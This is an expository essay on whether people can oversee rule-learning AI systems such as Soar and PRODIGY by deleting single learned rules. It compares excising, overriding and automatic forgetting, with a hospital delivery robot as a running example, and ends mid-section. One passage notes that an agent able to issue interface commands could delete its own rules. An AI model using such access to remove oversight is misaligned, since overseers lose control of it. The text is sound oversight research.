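# Removing single learned rules as a means of overseeing AI systems

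## What is a learned rule, and what does removing one mean?

A production system is a computer program that keeps its knowledge as separate if-then rules. Some production systems also learn new rules as they solve problems. Each new rule has its own name and place in memory, so a person can delete one and leave the others in place. Soar and PRODIGY both work this way. Soar is an architecture for building AI agents that dates from the early 1980s and is still in use. PRODIGY is a planning program that Jaime Carbonell and Steven Minton conceived as a testbed for machine learning. A neural network has no comparable unit to delete, because it spreads what it learns over a great many numerical weights. Removing one piece of what it has learned is a research problem known as unlearning.

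People usually favor rule-based systems because they can read the rules. They can also remove a single rule, which may be more useful to someone overseeing the system. Soar's and PRODIGY's designers built ways to discard rules to keep the programs fast, not to oversee them, so the idea needs testing. The test depends on what a learned rule is and what counts as removing it.

### Rules and working memory

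A production rule has conditions (the "if" part) and actions (the "then" part). The system stores its rules in long-term memory and compares their conditions with a separate working memory, which holds the current situation, including sensor readings, goals and the results of half-finished reasoning. When all of a rule's conditions match, the rule fires and its actions change working memory, which may let other rules match. One example in the Soar manual is a rule that suggests moving one block onto another whenever there are two blocks on the table.

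Many rule-based systems pick one matching rule at a time and carry it out, but in Soar all the matching rules fire in parallel. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) stresses that a Soar rule is a piece of knowledge that contributes to a decision, not an option for action. Some rules propose an operator (Soar's term for a step such as driving forward or adding two numbers), others create preferences among the proposed operators, and others carry out the selected operator. A fixed procedure selects the operator by weighing the preferences, so a single rule seldom determines on its own what a Soar agent does.

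A system's base rules are the ones it starts with. It can use them to work out answers step by step, though often slowly. Learned rules are the ones it adds later.

### How a solved problem becomes a rule

Soar learns when it reaches an impasse, which means it can't continue with the rules it has. Its rules may propose no operator, or propose several without enough preferences to decide between them, or Soar may select an operator that no rule can carry out. Soar then opens a substate, called a subgoal in the older papers, where it can reason at length about the impasse, for instance by simulating what each option would lead to. As soon as a rule firing in the substate adds something to the state above, Soar treats the addition as a result and builds a new rule, called a chunk, from it.

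The Soar manual's chapter *Procedural Knowledge Learning* describes how Soar builds a chunk by working backwards through its record of every rule firing in the substate. Soar starts with the firing that produced the result and checks what each condition matched. If an item belonged to the state above, it becomes a condition of the chunk. If it arose inside the substate, Soar goes back to the firing that created it and repeats the check until no local items are left. The chunk therefore omits the intermediate steps. Soar then replaces particular objects with variables wherever the record permits, keeps constraints such as "less than 7", and stores the chunk. The next time those conditions hold, the chunk fires at once and the impasse never occurs. In some agents, a single chunk replaces hundreds of rule firings.

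How much one chunk covers depends on the learning algorithm. The manual compares an arithmetic agent under two versions of Soar: it learned 1,263 rules in version 9.4 and 8 in version 9.6. The older chunk that the manual prints applies only to a subtraction with particular digits in particular columns, while its newer counterpart covers borrowing across columns for any digits that meet certain inequalities. "One rule" can thus be a sliver of a skill or most of it, and anybody who proposes to oversee a system rule by rule should ask which. (Chunking is also off by default in current Soar, so an agent learns this way only if its builder turns the mechanism on.)

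The term "chunk" comes from psychology, where it means a symbol that stands for a pattern of other symbols. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes chunking and tests whether this simple process, which learns from the program's own experience, could serve as a general learning mechanism without a separate critic to analyse the program and propose changes.

Around the same time, *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) gave a general method for turning proofs into rules. The learner needs a concept to learn, one example of it, a set of base rules (the "domain theory"), and a criterion for which terms the new rule may use, so that the rule is efficient to apply. In the first worked case, the concept is "x is safe to stack on y", which holds if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. The example is a red box, with volume 1 and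 density 0.1, on a blue end table.

The learner first explains the example. Weight is volume times density, so the box weighs 0.1; end tables weigh 5 by default; 0.1 is less than 5, so the box is lighter, so it is safe to stack. Then it goes back through this proof and works out what would have to be true of any x and y for each step to go through. What comes out is a single rule:

```
volume(x, v) and density(x, e) and v × e < 5 and end-table(y)
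    → safe-to-stack(x, y)
```

The learned rule leaves out the colours because the proof never used them. It is also narrower than the concept, since it covers only end tables and has no condition on fragility. The 5, which was a default assumption about end tables in the base rules, appears in the learned rule only as a number.

Soar's designers developed chunking independently of explanation-based generalization, and *Mapping Explanation-Based Generalization onto Soar* (Rosenbloom and Laird, 1986) describes the two methods as similar but not the same. One difference is that Mitchell and colleagues' learner tries to prove that an example falls under a stated concept, whereas Soar makes its chunk from reasoning it has just done for some other purpose. The similarity matters more for removal, because both methods compress a chain of steps into one rule and leave the base rules that supplied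 those steps in memory.

PRODIGY uses explanation-based learning to learn control rules, which guide its search for a plan by selecting, rejecting or preferring options. In *Strategies for Learning Search Control Rules*, Minton and Carbonell (1987) had the program learn from solutions, failures and clashes between goals, using theories of both the domain and the problem solver itself to build its explanations. When a choice fails, PRODIGY explains why it had to fail and stores a rule that rejects such choices in future. Zito-Wolf (1991), reviewing Minton's book on PRODIGY in *Book Review*, notes that most of the useful rules came from failed choices or goal clashes, not from successes. Other planners have learned rejection rules too. *Learning Search Control Rules with EBL*, a tutorial slide on work by Kambhampati, Katukam and Qu (1995), gives roughly this example: if a part must be polished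 at some stage and did not start out polished, reject rolling it as the way to make it cylindrical.

Zito-Wolf also points out that explanation-based learning, like chunking, can only restate what the system's existing knowledge already implies.

### A delivery robot

In this invented example, a robot carries parcels around a hospital. It starts with three base rules, B1 to B3, and learns three more. In the rules, d stands for any door.

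```
B1  unlocked(d) → passable(d)
B2  passable(d) and on-shortest-route(d) → choose(d)
B3  choose(d) and carrying-parcel → deliver-through(d)

L1  unlocked(d) and on-shortest-route(d) → choose(d)
L2  unlocked(d) and on-shortest-route(d) and carrying-parcel
        → deliver-through(d)
L3  ward-door(d) and night → reject(d)
```

L1 arises when the robot comes to a junction with several doors and has no preference among them. It reaches an impasse and opens a substate. There B1 derives passable(d) from the fact that one door is unlocked, and B2 derives choose(d), which goes back to the state above as the result. Now the tracing begins. B2 tested on-shortest-route(d), which was already present in the state above, so that becomes a condition. B2 also tested passable(d), but B1 had created that inside the substate, so the search moves back to B1 and finds unlocked(d). The two conditions and the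 result make up L1, and "passable" has vanished. (In a real Soar program B1 and B2 would need an extra condition restricting them to the substate. Otherwise they would fire straight away and there would be no impasse to learn from.)

Soar learns L2 in a later episode, when the robot has a parcel and works out in a substate which door to deliver it through. By then L1 produces choose(d) in one step, and B3 uses it to produce deliver-through(d). Soar traces that result back to B3's conditions, which include carrying-parcel and choose(d), and then traces choose(d) back to L1 and its two conditions. Soar can build chunks from other chunks as readily as from hand-written rules. L2 therefore derives partly from L1, and B1 and B2 played no direct part in the episode. The text of L2 doesn't show this, because it would be the same if the robot had worked through all three base rules. Only a dependency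 record, a stored account of what the system derived from what, would show which rules it used.

L1 and L2 are shortcuts through the three base rules, but L3 depends on further knowledge. One night the robot picks an unlocked ward door on its shortest route, the night staff turn it back, and the delivery fails. A learner like PRODIGY would explain the failure and store a rule against repeating it. The explanation cannot come from B1, B2 and B3, because none of them covers wards or the time of day. It has to rest on a further fact, here that night staff do not let robots through ward doors.

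L3 also has a different kind of effect. In *Integrating Planning and Learning*, Veloso, Carbonell and colleagues (1995) describe how PRODIGY combines its control rules. It first applies the matching select rules to get a set of candidates, then removes any candidate that a reject rule points to. Prefer rules only order the candidates that remain. One rejection is therefore enough to remove an option, however many rules favour it. The robot works the same way, so reject(d) removes a door from consideration whatever L1, L2 or the base rules conclude about it. Veloso and colleagues warn that careless select and reject rules can cut off a correct solution, so a rule like L3 can do harm as well as prevent it.

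### Five interventions

If a supervisor no longer wants the robot to act on L1, "removing" the rule could mean several things, which leave the system in different conditions.

The supervisor can excise L1, which means deleting it from memory by name. The term comes from Soar, whose *production* command has an excise option that takes either a rule's name or a class of rules, such as all chunks.

Disabling L1 would stop it from acting but keep it stored, so that the supervisor could restore it later. The same command page lists no option for this. It lists an option that halts the whole agent when a given rule fires, and a "disable" setting that only stops the program from reporting when a rule fires. A supervisor could still remove a rule temporarily by saving its text, excising the rule, and loading the text again when needed.

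Overriding L1 means adding a rule that defeats it while leaving L1 in place and working. L3 already overrides L1 at ward doors at night. If the supervisor wrote a rule rejecting the pharmacy door, L1 would still match that door and produce choose(d), but the robot would not go through. The override applies only when the new rule's conditions are met and only while that rule stays in memory.

Forgetting is automatic deletion of rules by a fixed criterion. A system may delete rules that go unused, or, like PRODIGY, rules that take more time to check than they save. No person decides to delete L1 in particular. A harmful rule that is quick to check and often useful to the search would easily survive.

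Finally, the supervisor can edit the base rules, say by changing B1 so that a door must be both unlocked and free of building work to count as passable. This changes what the robot can derive from now on, but it doesn't change L1, which the robot compiled from the old B1 and which still tests only whether the door is unlocked. The Soar manual warns of a closely related problem in which a chunk can be wrong because it depends on facts from long-term memory that the agent later revises. Whoever corrects a base rule may therefore need to find and excise the learned rules that came from it.

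Turning learning off is none of these, since it prevents new rules and leaves the old ones active.

### Reading, predicting and removing

Reading a rule, predicting its effects and removing it are separate abilities, and in real systems someone can often do one without being able to do the others. They are easy to confuse with a rule as short as L1, because all three look trivial.

One chunk in the Soar manual, from an agent that moves blocks with a gripper, has 14 conditions and 2 actions and condenses five rule firings. A patient person can read it, but seeing where it came from is harder. Soar's developers acknowledge that their newer learning method makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed". They wrote a separate tool, the explainer, that lets a user go through the contributing rule firings one at a time.

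A rule's text alone is not enough to predict what the rule will do. Someone who read only L1 would expect the robot to go through an unlocked ward door at midnight, but L3 prevents that. A rule can also be easy to read and still lack a condition it needs. Soar counts a chunk as correct only if it produces exactly the results that the original reasoning would have produced, but by default the chunk omits the reasons why the agent preferred one operator to another in the substate. In some agents, those preferences help produce the right answer. Suppose that another rule had steered the robot away from doors with stairs behind them while it worked out L1. L1 would not mention stairs, so someone reading it could not tell that the condition was missing.

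Removing a rule requires neither of these abilities. The excise command needs only a name, so a technician can delete L1 without understanding it, or delete every chunk without looking at any of them. A researcher with a full printout may understand every rule but have no access to the running robot. The command alone gives the technician no assurance about what the robot will do at the next door, which has to be predicted from the five rules still in memory.

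## Why might removing a rule matter more than reading it?

The case for valuing the power to remove a rule above the ability to understand it rests on four premises.

1. People often cannot foresee what a learned rule will do among thousands of others, even when they can read it.
2. A stored rule has a name and a boundary, so a person can remove it without understanding it.
3. Removing the rule stops the unwanted behaviour and changes little else.
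4. The removal lasts. The system does not recover the behaviour from the knowledge it still has, or learn the same rule again.

If all four premises are true, a supervisor who has read a rule without understanding it can still remove its effects. Premises 3 and 4 concern how a system behaves after the deletion, and only tests on actual systems can settle them. The argument depends on both premises, because a supervisor gains little from a removal that breaks other behaviour or that the system soon undoes.

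This argument is reconstructed from claims that different authors made for different purposes. Leech, Schoots and Skalse (2020) come closest to making it. They asked whether inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces a set of logical clauses, might be safer than neural networks. They treat editing and transparency as separate safety properties but do not rank editing above transparency. By editing, they mean changing a model to give it some desired property without running the learner again. A person can do this with logical clauses by adding or removing a few.

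### Reading one rule among thousands

The Soar manual prints a chunk from its arithmetic agent in full. In the newer version of Soar, this chunk makes 37 tests of working memory and has one action. A patient reader can work out that it writes the answer digit in a subtraction when the top digit is too small and the next column has a zero on top, so the borrow must come from the column after that, as in the units of 500 − 7.

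Reading the chunk does not show which other rules would match the same column. A person could read all eight of the newer version's rules in an afternoon, but not the older version's 1,263, so premise 1 depends partly on the learning algorithm. Deletion is also less precise in the newer version because its rules are broader.

Other Soar agents have learned far more rules. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992), in *Learning 10,000 Chunks*, studied Dispatcher-Soar, an agent that works out how to get a message to the right people in a large organisation. It started with 1,819 rules and learned 10,112 more while solving 200 problems. About 38% of the learned rules store answers from a staff database, and a reader could probably predict what one of those does. Another 30% help the agent choose between methods, so the effect of each depends on what other rules propose and prefer. Doorenbos and colleagues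 acknowledged that, for large learning systems, "we do not know what such systems will be like". A year later, Doorenbos (1993), in *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, reported a system that had learned 113,938 rules. Reading them at one minute each would take about 1,900 hours, close to a working year.

Soar's own users seem to have trouble with this. In *Characteristics of Long-term Learning in Soar*, Kennedy and De Jong (2003) report from discussions with other Soar researchers that many of them run it with learning switched off, because they want to model some feature of problem solving and chunking makes Soar's behaviour difficult to understand. The report is informal, but it comes from people who know the system well and can print any rule. The evidence is also indirect, since neither Doorenbos nor Kennedy and De Jong measured how well a person can predict an agent's behaviour from its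 chunks.

The difficulty starts with very small rule sets. Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a chapter that goes back to a 1977 article, trace it to the fact that production rules never call one another. One rule changes working memory, and any other rule may react to the change. To follow the program, a reader has to keep the whole of working memory in mind and scan every rule at every step. Their example is a program by Waterman that adds two single-digit numbers. It has five rules, tries them in a fixed order, and stores what it works out as new rules, so that after adding 4 and 2 it has twelve. If someone moves the fifth rule to the front at the start, the program cannot add at all, although the text of every rule is the same as before. (Soar has no such order, but there the preferences that other rules create can matter just as much.)

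Some evidence counts against premise 1. Leech and colleagues cite a study of 16 people in which access to a learned logic program let them apply a concept they could not work out for themselves, though more complex programs made this harder. People can evidently learn something from reading a short program, so the premise is more plausible for thousands of rules than for a handful.

### A name and a boundary

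Rules in a production system don't call one another, which makes the system hard to read but makes single rules easy to remove. In a conventional program, procedures call one another by name, so whoever removes one has to deal with every call to it, and removing one at random generally cripples the program. Davis and King point out that the lack of calls between production rules lets a person add or delete one without editing any other. They suggest that someone could keep removing rules from many production systems and still see "reasonable" behaviour. The survey *Inductive Logic Programming* similarly notes that a person can add or delete whole clauses in a logic program without worrying about their order.

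This is good support for premise 2, but not for premise 3, which is about behaviour. Davis and King call a program highly modular if someone can change one unit with "no unanticipated change to other functional units". A production system clearly qualifies if the units are the texts of the rules, since L1 reads the same after someone deletes L3, but the deletion still changes the robot's behaviour at a ward door at night. The remark about "reasonable" behaviour does bear on premise 3, but Davis and King offer it as a thought experiment. They also expect the result to vary. An expert system with overlapping rules should survive several deletions, whereas a psychological model with the fewest rules that will do the job should degrade fastest.

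### Choosing a rule by trial

Being able to delete any rule helps a supervisor only if they know which one to delete. They can look for it by reading the rules, or by disabling a rule, rerunning a set of cases and comparing the results.

Suppose the hospital's night staff now allow robots onto the wards, but the delivery robot still won't take parcels to ward 6 after dark. A technician replays recordings of twenty night deliveries in a simulator, first with every rule active and then with one rule disabled at a time. With every rule active, the robot turns away from the ward door each time. It does the same with L1 or L2 disabled, but with L3 disabled it goes in. The technician now knows that L3 was keeping the robot out, and can delete that rule without reading it.

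Learning has to be off during the comparison, or the agent may build new chunks partway through, making the two runs differ by more than one rule. Chance can also produce a difference. When Kennedy and De Jong compared runs of a simulated tank, they fixed the random seed for the tank's surroundings but still needed several runs, because Soar itself behaves partly at random.

Testing 113,938 rules one at a time would take 113,938 reruns. If a single rule is responsible, the technician can instead disable half of the learned rules, see whether the behaviour stops, and keep dividing whichever half contains the responsible rule, which takes at most 17 reruns. The technician could also start with the rules that fired during the incident, since Soar's user interface gives access to data on chunk use.

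A trial is most informative when the behaviour stops. If the behaviour continues with L1 disabled, L1 may have played no part in it, another rule may duplicate L1, or the base rules may lead to the same conclusion by a longer route, which is the worry behind premise 4. The trial alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. Halving the set has a similar weakness, because if either of two rules is enough to produce the behaviour, disabling only one won't stop it.

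*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a program that prunes its rules automatically, without anyone having to read them. A language model writes rules for tasks such as finding names in a text, then revises them based on their mistakes. When learning ends, the program removes each rule in turn and rescores the remaining set on examples that it held back from the rule-writing. It drops the rule if the score does not fall. The score, called F1, combines the share of the system's matches that are correct with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

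Such a test can miss a faulty rule. RuleChef was used to mark personal information in decisions of the European Court of Human Rights, and its QUANTITY rule, which looked for quantities, made two matches in the held-back examples. Both were correct, so those examples gave no reason to drop the rule. On new text, it also matched case numbers that look like fractions, such as 1432/03, and the F1 score for quantities was 5.7 out of 100. RuleChef gives less weight to a rule with so few matches when two rules conflict, but this one still stayed in the final set.

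The technician's twenty recordings could mislead in the same way. If L3 also kept the robot out of an isolation ward at night, and none of the recorded deliveries went there, the trial would not show that effect.

Many learned rules never fire during a test. Kennedy and De Jong counted how often three Soar agents used their learned rules, called chunks, and found that between 42% and 54% of the chunks never fired in the entire run. Rerunning the same problems without one of those chunks would show no difference, so the technician would learn nothing about what that chunk might do when its conditions are met.

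Even a rule that fires often can do harm that doesn't show in an overall score. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built GAM Changer, a tool that doctors and data scientists use to edit risk-prediction models. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, they warn that someone who watches only overall accuracy may make a change that hurts an underrepresented group, so the tool also reports accuracy on subgroups that the user selects. Anyone who selects rules by trial should also check accuracy on subgroups.

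### What reading adds

Reading a rule requires no test cases, so it can expose a fault before the fault has shown up anywhere. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One of the project's programs learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent them home. The researchers could see the problem by reading the rule, before any patient's care depended on it.

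Selecting rules by trial would probably have kept the asthma rule. The rule agreed with the hospital records, so removing it would have made the predictions fit them less well, and more records of the same kind would not have helped.

The researchers' next decision is strong evidence against ranking removal above reading. Their most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset scored 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they could have removed it, for example by retraining without asthmatic patients. They still chose the less accurate logistic regression, because it let them look for other dangerous patterns, and they could not tell which ones the networks had learned.

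Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to data on 14,199 patients from the same project. The model contained the asthma pattern, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death. These two patterns looked suspicious too, and the original project had recognised neither. In an interview with Sylvia (2024), *Opening the "Black Box"*, Caruana said that effects of this kind "have been in all models" without anyone knowing.

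Reading also helps a supervisor justify a deletion to other people. A trial can show them that the behaviour stopped, but they may want to know why the rule was wrong. A doctor on Wang and colleagues' team found that a model of sepsis risk in children had a peak at a body temperature of 96°F. There is no physiological reason why a child at 96°F should be in more danger than one at 95°F, so the doctor smoothed the peak away. Another doctor can check that reasoning without running the model. GAM Changer keeps a history of edits where users can record their reasons and reverse any change.

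Deleting a rule may leave a gap, and someone has to decide how to fill it. When Kovács and colleagues inspected RuleChef's rules, they saw what was wrong with QUANTITY and wrote one sentence of feedback telling the system never to match patterns like 1432/03. After a 92-second round of repairs that also covered two other rules, the F1 score for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. Dropping the rule would have stopped its false matches but also lost its correct ones. Caruana and colleagues likewise suggest that an expert could remove the asthma term from their model or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The expert has to know what the term means to redraw it.

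Changing rules can help people understand them. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 43 people worked with a model that explained its decisions as a tree of rules. Those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them. In a preliminary study with 14 participants, however, most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning to a more accurate suggested set. A supervisor who relies on reading may therefore delete a good rule because it looks odd. Rerunning some test cases without the rule is one way to catch that mistake.

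## How does Soar remove rules, and with what results?

A person running Soar can delete any rule with one command, but the theory behind Soar does not include deletion. Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, proposed Soar in 1990 as a theory of human cognition. According to *Long-Term Symbolic Learning* (Kennedy and Trafton, 2007), production rules are the only form of long-term memory in this theory, and the system keeps all of them indefinitely. Researchers later experimented with automatic forgetting because agents that kept everything became slow or used too much memory.

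### Finding and excising rules

According to Soar's command reference, the classes of rules that the excise command can delete include chunks, rules that a programmer wrote, rules that have never fired, and reinforcement-learning rules. Reinforcement-learning rules contain numbers that Soar adjusts based on the rewards an agent receives. Penn State's *The EXCISE command*, an undated help page for an older version, covers deletion by name and deletion of all chunks. It has no class for rules that have never fired, so that option was probably added later.

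Other commands help a supervisor decide what to delete. The *find* command searches for rules by their conditions or actions, and can search only the chunks. A supervisor of the delivery robot could use it to list every learned rule that rejects a door. The *watch* command reports each time a chosen rule fires. If a rule does not fire when the supervisor expects it to, the *matches* command checks its conditions and marks the first one that fails. For L3 at noon, it would mark the condition that it is night.

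The *firing-counts* command lists rules by how often they have fired, or only those that have never fired. Reinitialising the agent resets these counts. A technician who restarted the robot and then excised all never-fired rules could therefore delete rules that had fired every day for a year. The reference does not limit this option to chunks, so it could also delete base rules.

Excising a rule may also speed up the agent less than a supervisor expects. Soar's rules are written separately, but the program that matches them against working memory shares structure among them. The command reference warns that removing a rule that uses a lot of memory may not make the agent faster, because other rules may still need the same structure.

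### What the agent cannot reach

All these commands are for the human user, who can see which chunks fire and excise them through the user interface. Kennedy and De Jong note that Soar's designers deliberately gave the agent's reasoning no access to data about the agent's own workings.

This division is useful for oversight because the delivery robot can't look through its rules, find that L3 is keeping it from making a delivery, and delete L3. But the protection depends on the surrounding software, since an agent that could type commands into the interface would have the same powers as the user. The agent can also keep learning, and a new rule may override an old one without deleting it.

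The same division prevents an agent from deleting its own mistakes. If it has learned a faulty chunk and no person is there to excise it, the agent has to recover in some other way.

### Correcting the decision and keeping the rule

Chunking adds rules without modifying existing ones or analysing long-term memory, so it can't repair a faulty chunk. In *Recovery from Incorrect Knowledge in Soar*, Laird (1988) instead corrected the agent's decisions and left its long-term knowledge unchanged. He demonstrated this approach for control knowledge, which guides the choice between operators, and described how to extend it to other kinds. The approach works for any task, needs no change to Soar's architecture, and lets the agent make corrections in parallel with its normal processing.

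The delivery robot can illustrate the idea. Suppose that builders put a steep ramp behind the pharmacy door. L1 still chooses the door, because it has no condition about ramps. The robot gets stuck, reconsiders the decision, and learns a new rule:

```
L4  steep-ramp(d) → reject(d)
```

L4 overrides L1 at the pharmacy door, just as a rule written by the supervisor would.

With a correction like L4, the overseer does not have to work out which rule was at fault, because L4 blocks the door whether L1, L2 or the base rules favour it. If the overseer excised L1 instead, L2 or the base rules could still lead to the same choice. Adding L4 also leaves L1 working at all the doors where it gives the right answer. If L4 turns out to be a mistake, the overseer can excise it and restore the old behaviour.

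However, the faulty rule remains active wherever the correction doesn't apply. If the robot had learned to reject only the pharmacy door, it would get stuck again at the next steep ramp. The supervisor also has more to keep track of, since memory now holds both the faulty rule, L1, which looks the same as before, and L4, which corrects it. The robot's good behaviour at ramps now depends on L4 staying in memory.

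People can take part in such corrections. Laird, Yager and colleagues built Robo-Soar, which controls a robot arm and learns from a person's advice how to move blocks. It can then do similar tasks without guidance. When its knowledge is wrong, the person can tell it which features of the situation are relevant, and Robo-Soar combines this advice with its own problem solving to correct itself. The person influences what the system learns but does not delete or write rules, and would still have to check that it had learned the right thing.

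### Excising idle chunks in TankSoar

Every rule an agent keeps takes time to match and may add to the options the agent has to consider. After enough learning, this extra work can take more time than the rules save, which researchers call the utility problem. Kennedy and Trafton found that Soar and ACT-R, another architecture for modelling human thought, both eventually slowed down even on very simple tasks.

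Kennedy and De Jong wanted to know whether learning ever stops and how much of its learning an agent later uses. They ran Soar on long series of problems in four domains. In the first, Soar had to calculate an object's average velocity and the distance it covered. In the second, it had to find the moves that would rearrange a set of blocks. In the third, it learned to classify chess endgames from 500 examples. The fourth was TankSoar, a simulation of tank warfare, in which each choice of the tank's next action counted as one problem.

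In small domains, the agents soon had nothing left to learn. There are 5,329 problems with four blocks, but in five runs Soar learned its last chunk after 13 to 76 of them, because its chunks were general enough to cover the rest. A simple tank stopped learning within 200 decision cycles, in each of which Soar matches its rules, selects an operator and applies it. A more sophisticated tank, which planned ahead, was still learning after 100,000 actions, although more slowly. The number of chunks is therefore most likely to keep growing in agents that continue to meet new situations.

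In the three domains where roughly half of the chunks never fired, most of the others fired ten times at most:

| | Physics | Chess endgames | Sophisticated tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks learned | 1,373 | 500 | 4,437 |
| Used at least once | 55% | 46% | 58% |
| Used more than ten times | 2% | 13% | 25% |

The blocks world was an exception. With three blocks, Soar learned only 13 chunks and used all of them.

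A chunk's age was a poor guide to its usefulness. In the physics problems, the newest chunks fired most, partly because of how the agent planned. It learned chunks while looking ahead at each option, and those chunks fired as soon as it selected the option. But the agent also used chunks from every earlier part of the run. Some other chunks were useful until later ones replaced them.

There were several ways to choose which chunks to remove, including at random. Kennedy and Trafton report that Markovitch and Scott (1988) trained another program on 5,000 problems and then removed its learned rules at random, a few at a time. Its performance, measured by how much it had to search, improved until about 90% of the rules were gone. But random deletion does not use information about which rules matter. Kennedy and De Jong also considered always removing the least recently used chunk, but expected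 that keeping the necessary records would take too much computation.

They decided to remove any chunk that went too long without firing. To choose the limit, they used records of earlier runs to count how many later firings the agent would have missed at each possible limit. The resulting curves showed a transition between chunks the agent used often and chunks it rarely used. They did not investigate what determines where the transition falls, so the limit that suits one agent may not suit another.

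The limit for the sophisticated tank was 5,000 decision cycles. Kennedy and De Jong compared ten runs with excision against ten without it. The tank that removed idle chunks took less total time over a long series of decisions, and the difference was statistically significant at the 99% level.

That is good evidence that forgetting can make this agent faster, but the evidence that the agent still performed as well is weaker. Kennedy and De Jong inferred that "the problem-solving capability of the system is unaffected" because they had deleted only chunks and left the base rules in place. They report no comparison of how well the tank fought with and without forgetting. Their inference holds only if the tank can rederive the knowledge in a deleted chunk in time to act. They also did not examine which chunks had been deleted. They concluded that Newell's premise of keeping all knowledge needed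 to be reconsidered, and that forgetting might be a fundamental part of cognition.

### Forgetting by decay

A fixed limit ignores how useful a chunk has been. After 5,000 cycles without firing, a chunk that has fired a thousand times is treated the same as one that has fired once. In *Effective and efficient forgetting of learned knowledge*, Derbinsky and Laird (2013) used a measure that accounts for both how often and how recently a rule has fired. Derbinsky had presented the work at the cognitive modelling conference ICCM in 2012, under a title beginning "Competence-Preserving Retention".

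The measure, called base-level activation, comes from ACT-R's model of human memory. If a rule has fired n times, its activation is

```
B = ln( t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d) )
```

where t₁ is the time since the first firing, t₂ the time since the second, and so on, and d sets how fast the effect of each firing fades. Soar forgets the rule when B drops below a threshold. The choice of d can therefore decide whether a rule survives, and it is not a settled constant of nature. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) complains that accounts of ACT-R differ over the decay rate of a learning event without explaining why.

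Soar now has a built-in option of this kind, called apoptosis after the process by which cells destroy themselves. The documentation for Soar's *rl* command gives defaults of 0.5 for d and −2 for the threshold. With these values, a chunk that has fired only once falls below the threshold after about 55 time steps, when 1/√t drops below e⁻². A chunk that fired ten times in quick succession would last about 5,500 steps, a hundred times as long.

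Recalculating every rule's activation at every step would be slow. Between firings, though, a rule's activation can only fall, so a program can work out at each firing when the rule will reach the threshold and not check it again until then. Derbinsky and Laird used this fact, together with an approximation for the effect of old firings, to make forgetting fast enough for an agent that has to react quickly.

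The agent forgot a rule with low activation only if it could probably rebuild that rule. Rules that a person had written were therefore exempt, as were chunks containing a number that reinforcement learning had already adjusted. Soar could recreate such a chunk by repeating the same reasoning, but it could not recover the adjusted number that way, because the adjustment came from experience.

In one test, Derbinsky and Laird used Liar's Dice, a game in which players hide their dice under cups and bid on how many dice of a given value are under all the cups. The agent learned by reinforcement how good each bid was in each situation. Because there are so many possible situations, it kept adding rules, and after 40,000 games without forgetting any, it was using about two gigabytes of memory. An earlier method of forgetting reduced this to 400 or 500 megabytes, but the agent won fewer games.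 With Derbinsky and Laird's method, memory use was between these amounts, and the agent won about as often as it did without forgetting.

This is better evidence about competence than the tank experiment, because Derbinsky and Laird measured how well the agent played. It suggests that a system can discard many learned rules without getting worse overall, as long as it keeps what it could not work out again. But the score is an average over many games, so a rule that matters in only one game in ten thousand would hardly affect it.

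Apoptosis is off by default. A user can apply it to all chunks or only to those that are also reinforcement-learning rules. It selects rules for removal based on their use, as the method in TankSoar did, whereas PRODIGY estimates how much search time each rule saves and adds.

### A prohibition that rarely fires

Forgetting by disuse makes sense for a shortcut like L1, which saves a little work each time it fires and none if it never fires. But L3, a prohibition on ward doors at night, may be important even if it fires only a few times a year.

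Suppose the robot goes through ten decision cycles a second. Under the 5,000-cycle limit, it would delete L3 after a little over eight minutes without a ward door, long before the next night. If one time step is one decision cycle, apoptosis with the default settings would also delete L3 during twelve hours of daytime, unless the rule had fired about 90 times at the end of the night. L1 would survive easily because it fires at junctions all day. To keep L3, a supervisor could choose a much longer limit, but it would have to exceed the longest stretch in which nobody sends the robot to a ward at night.

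Derbinsky and Laird's second condition, that the agent should forget only what it can rebuild, does not protect against this if nothing prompts the agent to rebuild the rule. If the robot forgets L1, it reaches the same impasse that first produced the rule and works out the answer again. If it forgets L3, it reaches no impasse. It immediately uses L1 to choose the ward door and goes ahead, even if it still has the fact about night staff from which it could derive L3. It may relearn L3 only after another failed delivery. That does little harm if the night staff turn the robot back, but it would be far more serious if L3 kept the robot out of an isolation ward.

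The supervisor can make it safer to excise the never-fired rules by first listing them, searching for any that reject an option, and reading those. They can also write important prohibitions by hand, because apoptosis deletes only chunks. Soar's documentation lists no setting that protects one particular chunk.

A gentler design would disable idle rules but keep them stored. ACT-R does something similar. Kennedy and Trafton explain that it does not retrieve knowledge whose activation is below a threshold, but it keeps that knowledge, and later experience can raise the activation again. Like a deleted L3, a disabled L3 would not stop the robot at the ward door, but the supervisor could find it in memory and restore it.

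Corrections like L4 are at risk for the same reason. L4 fires only at steep ramps, while L1, the rule it corrects, fires at every unlocked door on the robot's route. If the robot seldom meets a ramp, forgetting by disuse will delete the correction and keep the faulty rule, and the robot will get stuck at the pharmacy door again.

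## How does PRODIGY decide which rules to discard?

PRODIGY discards a rule when checking it takes more time than the rule saves. This criterion is closer to what PRODIGY's designers cared about than Soar's forgetting by disuse, which would keep a rule that fires often but saves no time. But the time a rule saves depends on which other rules are in memory. A supervisor who judges rules one at a time for safety will have the same difficulty, because a rule's effect on safety also depends on the other rules.

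### Why a correct rule can be a burden

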